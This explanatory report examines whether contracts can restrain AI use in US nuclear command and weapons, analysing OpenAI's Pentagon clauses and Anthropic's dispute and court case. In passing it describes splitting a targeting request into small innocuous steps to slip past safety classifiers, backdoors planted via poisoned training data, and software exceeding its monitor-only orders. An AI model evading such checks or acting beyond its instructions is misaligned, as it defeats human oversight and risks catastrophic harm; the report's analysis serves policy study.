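# Can contracts prevent catastrophic misuse of AI in nuclear command and weapons systems?

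## How AI enters nuclear command and weapons, and what a contract can forbid

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now sell their most capable systems, known as frontier models, to armed forces under contracts that often set conditions on use. Several governments have also promised that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons. It is not clear that either kind of commitment could prevent a catastrophe, meaning that AI helps cause a nuclear launch or a chain of events leading to one. The main buyer discussed here is the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War.

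Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people that detect an attack, advise the president and carry launch orders. The US system has over 200 components, according to *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) lists five functions of NC3, taken from the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy: detecting and characterising an attack, planning, convening the president and advisers, receiving and executing the president's orders, and managing the forces. The system must ensure that the weapons always work as ordered and can never be used without the president's authorisation. Nuclear surety consists of the devices, rules and inspections that serve this "always/never" rule.

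### From sensor to launch order

An alert begins when satellites and radars pick up what may be a missile in flight. Software turns their signals into tracks, and operators decide what the tracks mean. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) calls existing early-warning systems semi-automated in this sense. The Federation of American Scientists reports that early-warning sensors already use "simpler forms of AI", but it names no system. Lin (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that outsiders do not know how any particular country uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command.

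Proposals for better warning are easier to find. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software (software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote) for the US Space Force. It would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. Agahi also suggests comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and monitoring the sensors for faults. The second idea addresses a known problem, since technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

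The government then has to combine sensor data with its other information. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies to propose software for this. Its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and classified reports into one picture of space and missile threats within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The project concerns missile threats in general, not nuclear command specifically, and nothing is in service yet. The unit wants alerts that can support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows", which leaves open how much a person would do.

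Some intelligence software is designed to forecast further ahead. According to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a critical account, the firm Rhombus Power won a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform that supports strategic decisions. The article raises concerns about "left of launch" operations, in which a country uses sabotage, cyberattacks or strikes to stop an enemy's missiles before they leave the ground. It reports that Rhombus's software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which some 25,000 were accurate. That 78 per cent accuracy rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were, since it is easy to forecast that a quiet base will stay quiet. As an example of the software's benefits, company officials say it correctly identified activity at Pakistani bases as harmless when observers could have mistaken it for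 preparation for nuclear escalation.

If the warning looks real, officers bring the president into a conference and set out the options. Only the president can order nuclear use, and TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) puts the time available at tens of minutes at best. Gen. Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which directs the nuclear forces, said in November 2024 that he would much rather answer a president's request with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He was referring to planning, intelligence products and the status of his forces, and he ruled out letting a machine make the decision. Most of what officials have proposed is a decision-support system, meaning software that sorts information, assesses threats or recommends options while a person formally decides.

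The order then has to reach the crews. Maj. Gen. Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command told a 2025 panel that AI should pick the fastest and most secure path for the message, because a human operator could not tell which of a hundred signal paths an enemy had compromised. On the same panel, Col. Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to predict equipment failures and follow cybersecurity trends. TWZ reported these as ambitions, but work on cybersecurity has evidently started. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp cited NC3 cybersecurity as an example of continuing progress, though they said nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to ordinary planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Adm. Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, nonetheless listed AI integration among the things the Pentagon is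 doing as it rebuilds its nuclear forces, Salem reported in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*.

Officials talk most openly about taking people out of individual decisions when they discuss missile defence. Golden Dome is a planned US shield of sensors and interceptors, some of them in orbit. Its first stage is due by 2028 and the full version by 2035, according to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*. Its director, Gen. Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that command of the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move towards more automation as a threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme and accept that nobody could approve each shot against a mass attack. But they ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and they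 want people to write and rehearse the rules for that decision well in advance.

AI that controls only non-nuclear weapons, such as interceptors, could still contribute to nuclear war indirectly, though wasting an interceptor is not itself a catastrophe. Lin imagines an AI with authority to attack, by non-nuclear means, satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy may well mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war. This AI is not part of NC3, so a contract that kept AI out of nuclear command would not cover it.

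A prohibition therefore has to be worded around what the AI does, and Lin gives a rough way to sort these functions by risk. A use of AI is safer when mistakes do little harm, commercial firms do something similar, people have time to review the output and can check it against known facts, the rest of the system runs without the AI, and an independent mechanism can catch the worst failures. Predictive maintenance meets nearly all of these conditions, while recommending a response to an apparent attack meets few. A contract that prohibited all nuclear use would rule out both. Prohibiting only launch decisions would allow the maintenance work, but it would also allow software that tells the president an attack is under way.

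### What "in the loop" means

Officials answer most worries about AI and nuclear weapons with the phrase "human in the loop", which means that a system cannot act on a given decision until a person has authorised it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene before it does.

Each definition applies to a particular decision, so a system can have a human in the loop for one decision and out of it for another. Cotton told the Senate in 2025 that a human would stay in the loop for every action critical to informing or executing a presidential decision to begin or end nuclear use. Hays reads this statement as a sign of growing momentum towards AI in NC3. "Informing" could cover everything back to the sensors, but Lin doubts that the scope is so clear. He points out that a fully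 automated chain from radar data to a confident recommendation on the president's desk would technically keep the promise of a human in the loop, though the president would have nothing else to go on.

The 2025 panel shows the ambiguity. Lt. Gen. Andrew Gebara assured the audience that the human making the decision would always be the president. Neuman said the human's job was to make sure the data was right, because corrupted data would leave no way to judge the output. An arrangement could always leave the decision to the president without anyone making sure the data was right.

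### Three routes to catastrophe

An authorised user can put the system to a forbidden use. Suppose a company licenses a model for logistics under a contract that rules out targeting. In a crisis, a planning cell runs short of time, pastes in target data and asks for strike options. The users all have valid accounts and the software works as intended. A use restriction (a term that forbids the customer certain uses) addresses this kind of misuse more directly than any other, because the customer chooses to commit it.

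A permitted use can also go wrong, through error or over-reliance. In November 1979 a training tape ended up in an operational US warning computer and produced a false alarm. Lin argues that an AI judging all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains the data that a real attack would produce. Catching the mistake required someone who could look beyond the sensors. Nobody in such a case breaks a prohibition. A contract could still help by requiring tests, or a second source of information before an alert goes up the chain of command, but most of the public argument has been about prohibitions rather than requirements like these.

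Finally, the system can act outside its instructions. For example, software defending a communications network might have orders only to monitor and report, yet disconnect a relay it classifies as compromised and so delay an order to stand down. An attacker could cause something similar on purpose. The Federation of American Scientists warns that poisoned training data can plant hidden backdoors, and that malicious inputs can hijack a decision tool already in service. Because a contract cannot bind or deter software, its terms can at most oblige the people involved to build in limits, test them, and take responsibility when they fail.

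In practice the routes overlap. People tend to defer to computer output (automation bias), and the Federation of American Scientists describes how this can turn a human in the loop into a human on the loop, who only monitors decisions. If the contract requires human authorisation, a tired crew could gradually move from permitted use into a breach without anyone deciding to break the rule.

### How a military AI purchase works

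A supplier usually starts with a usage policy, its general rules for customers. The policy alone is weak protection because the supplier can rewrite it, and it binds a government buyer only as far as the contract incorporates it. In the contract, the parties may copy the supplier's prohibitions, negotiate narrower ones, or agree to an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use the model for anything the law permits. The 2026 disputes were about these terms. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work, and Anthropic refused the Pentagon's conditions and went to court.

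Deals can move quickly. In CBN News' *Inside the Pentagon's Tech Disruptors*, Sarah Pearson of the Defense Innovation Unit said the unit posts a problem on its website, narrows the field over about 90 days, and has companies on contract within three to four months. The missile-threat project described above follows this pattern. Vendors need a facility security clearance and Top Secret clearances for their staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026), and they demonstrate their products in an unclassified test environment. A successful prototype can lead to a production contract with no further competition. Much of the bargaining over terms may therefore be finished before anyone has run the software on the real data it will handle.

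After that the model moves to a classified network, which has no link to the public internet. A supplier can watch for abuse and close accounts on its commercial service, but on a classified network the government controls access, and the supplier's staff see only what the contract and their clearances allow. If the government runs its own copy of the model, the supplier may have no way to shut it off.

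When one side breaks a contract, the other can claim damages, which means money for the loss the breach caused. It is hard to put a figure on what a software company loses when a customer misuses its model in a war plan. The injured side can also terminate the contract if the terms or the seriousness of the breach allow it, and the government can ordinarily end a federal contract for its own convenience, even without a breach. A supplier can also refuse service by withholding access or updates, or by training the model to decline certain requests. Refusal is the only one of these remedies that might work before the harm occurs, but a supplier that stops work without a right to do so may itself be in breach. US courts seldom order the federal government to comply with a contract term, and far more often award damages for the breach.

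### Five questions for judging a safeguard

The same questions apply to a contract term, a statute, a company pledge, a promise between governments or a lock on a warhead.

1. Does its wording cover the act? A ban on AI launching weapons leaves out AI that assesses warnings, and the 1979 alarm began with a warning.

2. Can a breach be seen? Someone has to have access to the records, understand what they show, and be free to report it. On a classified network these may be three different people, or nobody.

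3. Can someone stop it in time? The missile-threat software is supposed to deliver its picture in two to five seconds, and a president may have minutes. Lawsuits take months.

4. Does the penalty matter to those who decide? Damages come out of public funds, and the officer or official who chose the forbidden use may never feel them. A supplier's threat to leave carries weight if the buyer would miss the product.

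5. Does the safeguard survive if one party walks away? A supplier can quit or go bankrupt, an agency can buy from a competitor, and a government can withdraw from an agreement. A physical device that blocks an unauthorised launch, by contrast, stays in place when a contract lapses, for as long as its owner chooses to maintain it.

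## OpenAI's classified agreement with the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It already held a $200 million prototype award from 2025, according to the procurement database HigherGov. The new deal came within hours of the collapse of the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic, and many people wondered how OpenAI had obtained limits that the Pentagon had refused Anthropic. OpenAI answered the next day in a blog post, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which quotes several clauses and describes the technical safeguards around them.

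Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon released the full contract. OpenAI staff did not respond when The Intercept (2026) asked them for specific contract language in March. OpenAI chose the public excerpts, so unpublished clauses may strengthen or weaken everything described below.

### What the published clauses permit and forbid

The opening clause lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", which makes this an "any lawful use" contract. The use must also be consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". Howard and Versweyveld (2026) find in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that these conditions add little restraint. The Pentagon decides what its operations require, and it would probably also write the protocols, since none are established yet for such systems.

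The clause on weapons bars the Pentagon from letting the system "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The ban does not apply where no rule requires human control. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, asks only for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not require a person to approve each use of force, as The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* points out. The word "independently" narrows the ban further. If a model picks a target and a hurried operator passes the choice on to the weapon, the Pentagon could argue that the model did not direct the weapon independently.

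Congress makes the statutes, but the Pentagon writes its own policy and can change it without asking OpenAI. Suppose a policy requires an operator to approve every interceptor launch, and the secretary of defense withdraws it during a crisis. Read literally, the ban would no longer cover those launches, even though the contract had not changed. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Howard and Versweyveld quote, makes the same objection. He says the only real limit beyond obeying the law is obeying a policy that the Pentagon can change whenever it wants.

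Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026) cites a source close to the deal who said the restrictions reflect existing law and policy and were not an attempt to create new legal standards. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the agreement reflected a principle of "human responsibility for the use of force". Such responsibility does not necessarily require a commander to approve what a weapon does.

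For nuclear command, the clause on "other high-stakes decisions" matters more. The system may not "assume" decisions that require a human decision-maker's approval "under the same authorities", meaning the same laws, regulations and policies. As long as those rules reserve nuclear use for the president, an AI that ordered a launch on its own would put the Pentagon in breach. But assuming a decision means taking it over, and software that assesses a warning, ranks options or drafts a recommendation does not do that, at least formally.

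The surveillance terms have little to do with nuclear weapons, but they show that the parties could write a tighter clause when they wanted one. The original text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked what "unconstrained" meant and who would decide, and called such terms "weasel words". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried more specifically that the government could lawfully buy commercial data about Americans and have AI analyse it.

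On 2 March, after a public backlash, OpenAI announced an amendment that addressed this. It bars intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, and it records that "the Department understands" the limit to cover deliberate tracking with purchased personal data. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the parties had agreed on the language but had not formally signed it. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for surveillance that captures Americans incidentally, but the amendment explicitly prohibits a practice that Amodei considered legal. OpenAI has published no similar amendment to the weapons terms.

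OpenAI added that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the services without a new agreement. That assurance appears in the company's summary but not in the contract language it quotes, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is binding. Its scope is also uncertain. Poulson reported in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had a separate $3.5 million contract at the time with US Cyber Command, the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch. The same officer has led both Cyber Command and the NSA.

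### What the technical safeguards could catch

OpenAI relies on its control of the service as well as the contract's text. It argues that other AI companies have relied mainly on usage policies in national security work, whereas it will operate the service itself and can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. This is reasonable, because a supplier that runs the system can see a forbidden request and block it. However, none of the quoted clauses mentions these safeguards, so their legal status is hard to judge.

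In a cloud-only deployment, the models run in data centres and users reach them over a network. This should let OpenAI replace a faulty model, update its filters and perhaps suspend the service. But the government controls access to classified networks, and OpenAI has not explained whether it could do any of this if the Pentagon objected. Cloud delivery also doesn't show OpenAI what users do with an answer, which they can copy into a targeting program the company has never seen.

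The company also rules out edge devices, meaning hardware in the field that runs the model on board, such as a drone. This blocks weapons that must work when an enemy has jammed their communications. It does not block a drone that gets its targeting decisions from a server, as The Decoder notes, and a server connection does not ensure that a person is in charge. The rule excludes very little in nuclear command, because warning centres, planning cells and headquarters have network connections and could use a model without an edge device.

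OpenAI calls its layers of training and filtering the "safety stack." The company trains the model to refuse some requests, and separate programs called classifiers scan the model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI has said little about how this works on a classified network. The nearest public description is of Anthropic's earlier system, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a blog post by thezvi based on public and private sources. According to the post, that system's classifiers could refuse a request or flag it for later analysis. On-site engineers could also monitor queries, though thezvi did not know whether Anthropic's contract guaranteed this.

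A classifier of this kind could probably catch an officer who asked the model to choose targets and issue firing commands without review. It would have more trouble if the officer split the job into smaller requests, such as sorting some coordinates by priority and then putting the top entry into a standard message format. An exercise and a real war plan may also contain nearly identical text. Because the contract's limits depend on what law and policy require, the classifier would need information about the current rules, some of which may be secret, and about whether a person had reviewed the output, neither of which appears in the text it scans. The Decoder reported that Altman said OpenAI did not yet fully understand which safeguards a secure deployment needs.

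OpenAI's remaining safeguard is its staff. Engineers with security clearances will work alongside the military, and cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". In a memo that Axios obtained, Altman wrote that he wanted these researchers to track how the technology is used and advise the government on risks. They might spot what a filter misses, such as a logistics office whose account has begun sending missile tracks. But they would not approve each request before the model answers it, so they are not in the loop in the usual sense. A clearance also does not give them access to every programme, and access to nuclear planning is especially restricted. If the staff found a breach, they could tell the company and the Pentagon, but they could face prosecution for telling the public.

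The engineers also have a conflict of interest, because their main job is to make the system work for the customer. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) quotes Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, describing engineers "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on surveillance, targeting and killing. Such engineers would know the systems well but might hesitate to report the people they work with every day.

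OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if it found a violation. It does not say how much notice it would have to give, or whether it could cut off the service while the two sides disputed the violation.

### Does the contract freeze today's rules?

OpenAI claims that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must follow those versions even if the rules later change. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing. Howard and Versweyveld argue that the published wording does not achieve this.

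The excerpt from OpenAI's agreement lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes. Its limits on weapons and high-stakes decisions apply only where law or policy already requires human involvement, and neither limit specifies a date. The excerpt does cite one dated document, the 25 January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, but Howard and Versweyveld read that sentence as a description of the directive, not a promise to follow it.

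OpenAI's lawyers could argue that this sentence holds the Pentagon to the 2023 rules, since it uses the word "must" and drafters often cite a date to fix a version. But the sentence concerns testing. Even if a court held the Pentagon to the 2023 testing rules, the ban on directing weapons would still depend on what policy required at the time of use.

Howard and Versweyveld next argue that courts judge lawfulness when a party performs a contract, not when it signs. In 1871 a US railway gave a couple named Mottley free travel for life to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Supreme Court held in 1911 that the Mottleys could no longer enforce the deal. The case only partly supports the argument, because it shows that a new prohibition overrides an old contract, whereas the fear about OpenAI's contract is that the government will relax a rule. A customer can always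 promise to do less than the law allows, and that promise still binds it when the law becomes more permissive, but the published weapons clause in OpenAI's contract contains no such promise.

The argument then turns to the government, which cannot sign away its power to legislate. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1879), the Supreme Court let the state ban lotteries even though it had granted a lottery company a charter. *United States v. Winstar* (1996) is closer to OpenAI's situation. Federal regulators had promised favourable accounting treatment to savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress abolished that treatment in 1989. The contracts required the banks to comply with applicable statutes, which Howard and Versweyveld take to include future statutes. Congress could change the law, and the only question left was whether the government owed damages.

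The banks won on that question, so *Winstar* also gives OpenAI some support. A contract can require the government to pay for changing the rules even if it cannot stop the change. The principle also applies less strongly to the Pentagon's own policies than to acts of Congress. If the Pentagon promised never to use OpenAI's models for a certain task, Congress could still legalise the task, and the Pentagon could still do it with another company's model.

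Parties that want a contract to apply the law as it stood at signing can use a freezing clause, which appears mainly in international investment agreements. Howard and Versweyveld find none in the published text, and the experts they consulted could not recall seeing one in government procurement. They also doubt that a court would enforce one against the United States. OpenAI may have a freezing clause that it has not published, but it would then have withheld its best evidence that the agreement locks in that law.

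Howard and Versweyveld's conclusion is sounder than some of the cases they use to support it. The wording is the main evidence against OpenAI's reading, and the company's private intentions cannot outweigh it unless the Pentagon understood the words the same way. The surveillance amendment records the Pentagon's understanding, but the published weapons terms do not. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who had dismissed most of the text after "all lawful use" as "window dressing".

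Mulligan also argues that critics who do not trust the government to interpret laws and contracts honestly should not believe that Anthropic's explicit restrictions would have held either. The Decoder, which reports her argument, rejects it on the grounds that explicit exclusions leave less to interpret. That is true, and it would make a breach easier to recognise. Mulligan still has a point, because a clearer clause does not help anyone find a breach on a classified network in the first place.

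### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

If the contract's wording is weak, more depends on whether the model refuses. Documents that emerged in September 2026 show that the Pentagon asked for a model that would refuse less. The Intercept obtained them by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It received more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. One document, labelled P00003, expanded OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract. In it, the Pentagon sought a custom model with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). A separate document indicates that both sides agreed to a version of P00003 on 6 February, three weeks before the classified deal.

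OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that they agreed to those words. Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesman, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that the company had rejected the language, and that the signed contract does not contain it.

Some evidence counts against this account. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the released papers was marked as a draft. The government's lawyer first confirmed to the site that P00003 was the signed version. Hours later, after the site had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, told Biddle that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the executed contract. A draft and a final version could easily share a label, so the signed paper of 6 February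 does not prove which text the parties accepted.

Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the language. It may have had good reasons, since a model that won't discuss explosives or expected casualties is useless to much of an army, and a military version could drop those refusals and keep others. OpenAI had previously been more cautious on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house AI platform. There it accepted an "all lawful uses" clause but supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with the standard guardrails, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*.

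Under a target of "minimal refusal rates", a refusal to plan an unauthorised strike counts against a model as much as a refusal to explain how a shell works. OpenAI's promise not to supply "guardrails off" models would not rule out such a target, because a model can go through safety training and still refuse very rarely.

The same papers give the companies a role in scheduled "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", on the grounds that frontier AI companies have advanced skill in predicting risks. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, disputes that they have this skill and calls the idea dangerous. The companies would also be assessing the hazards of products they sell.

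### OpenAI's principles of July 2026

On 8 July, OpenAI published a set of principles for government work, which apply to its existing Pentagon agreement. The accompanying announcement, *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), repeats the three red lines from February, including "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", and calls them "contractual restrictions". The published clause is much narrower, covering only cases where the technology would direct the weapons independently and a rule requires human control.

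OpenAI's principles, unlike the contract excerpts, require human judgment to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". OpenAI acknowledges that reviewers may defer to a system, lack the time to assess its output or be unable to intervene. It therefore promises to consider whether a system allows real judgment, and not just whether a human is "nominally in the loop". For high-risk deployments, it wants government overseers with proper access, plus audit logs and misuse classifiers where the risk justifies them.

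The principles also leave the military much freedom. Appropriate human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", as long as people have set the type of target, the area and the duration. OpenAI does not rule out targeting, though systems that automate much of it require "heightened scrutiny". The company also accepts that its visibility may "appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. Nuclear command is surely one of those settings, but neither the principles nor the published clauses mention nuclear weapons.

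The principles, like a usage policy, bind the Pentagon only through a contract. OpenAI describes them as a kind of common law that will develop case by case. It says it will share the precedents inside the company, subject to legal and security obligations, so outsiders may see a revised rule without the case that led to it.

OpenAI does not claim that this is enough. It wants elected institutions to settle the largest questions and supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it was still unclear which uses OpenAI would have Congress restrict.

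### A model that ranks launch warnings

Suppose a missile-warning centre connects an OpenAI model to its incoming reports. In a tense hour, the sensors produce 40 detections, and the model ranks them by how likely each is to be a hostile launch. A duty officer decides which ones to send up the chain of command, but has time to examine only five. The ranking could lead the officer to examine a sensor fault first and never reach a real missile ranked sixth.

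The published clauses do not appear to forbid using a model to rank warnings. Ranking warnings is a lawful purpose unless a statute prohibits it. The model directs no weapon, so the weapons clause does not apply. It does not "assume" a decision that requires human approval, because the officer still chooses what to report and the president still decides how to respond. The sentence about testing covers autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, and the directive behind it concerns weapons, so the Pentagon could argue that the contract does not require testing for a ranking tool. The surveillance terms are irrelevant to foreign missiles.

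OpenAI's technical safeguards would not stop the tool either. The centre can use a cloud service, and a classifier would receive a table of tracks and a request to sort it. The July principles come closest to covering the case, since an officer who can check only five of 40 items may not be exercising meaningful judgment. But to apply them, OpenAI would have to know how many detections arrive in an hour and how long the officer takes to check each one.

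The officer, the commander and whoever connected the software would know about the tool. OpenAI's engineers would know if they had helped to build it. If a contractor or a military programmer had built it using general access to the model, the company might see only that a valid account was using the model for sorting, and its staff might lack permission to ask what the sorting was for.

Now suppose the centre removes the officer's choice, so that any detection the model scores above a set level automatically starts the conference call with the president. This breaches the contract only if law or policy requires a person to approve that call. If a policy requires it, the Pentagon is in breach until someone amends the policy, after which the arrangement is allowed. The model receives the same tracks and returns the same ranking throughout. Only the centre's own software and a procedure manual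 change, and OpenAI's classifiers do not scan either.

A clause could cover this case if it named the specific use. For example, it could forbid the Pentagon to use the model to help assess a possible nuclear attack unless a person had first checked the warning against a separate source. The Pentagon will sometimes accept language that specific, as the surveillance amendment shows. OpenAI would still need someone inside the warning centre to tell it whether the check took place.

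## Anthropic's refusal and the two court rulings

Anthropic wanted two named uses to stay forbidden even if the law allowed them, a restriction that OpenAI's published clauses lack. The Pentagon refused and then tried to shut the company out of government work. Two federal courts have since ruled on whether it could. Much of the detail comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin reviewed emails, memos and sworn statements from both sides.

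### From contract to blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon ran Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, on other contractors' platforms. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for military customers was looser than the commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning the use of weapons that attack without human intervention. Neither prohibition mentions nuclear weapons, and a warning centre could have used Claude to rank possible missile launches for a duty officer without breaking either.

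The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Lin describes these private negotiations as consistently respectful. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

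Press reports have claimed that the talks centred on a hypothetical missile attack on the United States. Lin's order does not mention such a scenario. The closest it comes is Michael's declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of its red lines. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

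Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but added that other vendors would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would let the government exclude its products from government systems and from contractors' government work. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to this.

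At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those, like the Pentagon, that already relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies began to comply the same day. Within days the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear warheads, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. The order does not specify what the work was.

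The formal justification came afterwards. On 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat. The next day, Hegseth made two designations under different statutes. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) notes that it did not receive the determination in the case on appeal until 19 March.

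### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Pentagon's case starts from accountability. Voters choose the president, the Senate confirms the secretary of defense, and Congress writes the laws that bind both, but nobody elected Amodei. If a company can rule out a lawful operation through a contract term, its directors are making military policy, and a new owner could change that policy. Anthropic's restrictions may appeal to people who fear autonomous weapons, but another supplier could forbid the use of its software to defend a particular ally.

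Thayer (2026) also makes a practical case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, speaking for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of critical software keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander who cannot be sure the software will work has to plan as if it won't. This would matter most in nuclear command. If an exception to a red line required a phone call, the call would use up some of the few minutes a president might have.

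The Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It therefore saw the restrictions as unnecessary and presumptuous. But if it had no such plans, accepting the restrictions would have hardly limited it, and a statement of intent does not bind the next secretary.

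In his statement of 26 February, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. On weapons, Anthropic argued that Claude, which it had trained and tested, was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. Manufacturers routinely set limits like this. A company that sells helicopter winches states a maximum load, and an air force that needs to lift more buys a different winch. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so "veto" does not seem the right word for what he wanted.

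The comparison with a winch works less well for surveillance. Anthropic gave two reasons for that restriction. The first was a flaw in the product, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. The second was that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. This second reason is a view about what the law should forbid, and the Pentagon can fairly reply that Congress should decide that. Anthropic can answer that Congress has not yet decided, and that a company need not supply the tools in the meantime. Elected lawmakers also decide less under an "any lawful use" term than it seems, because the Pentagon writes some of the limits itself, as with OpenAI's weapons clause.

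### What Anthropic could see or switch off

The Pentagon's fear of a veto assumed that Anthropic had a way to exercise one. Michael wrote in his memo that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt the military had crossed a red line. He described a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain backdoors.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, testified in a sworn declaration that the company could do none of this. After Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it has no control over the model and cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. A deployed model does not change by itself. Anthropic cannot see what users type. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.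 The company also cannot send out an update as a phone maker would, because changing the model means training a new one. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model with prompts that imitate real tasks before they put it into service.

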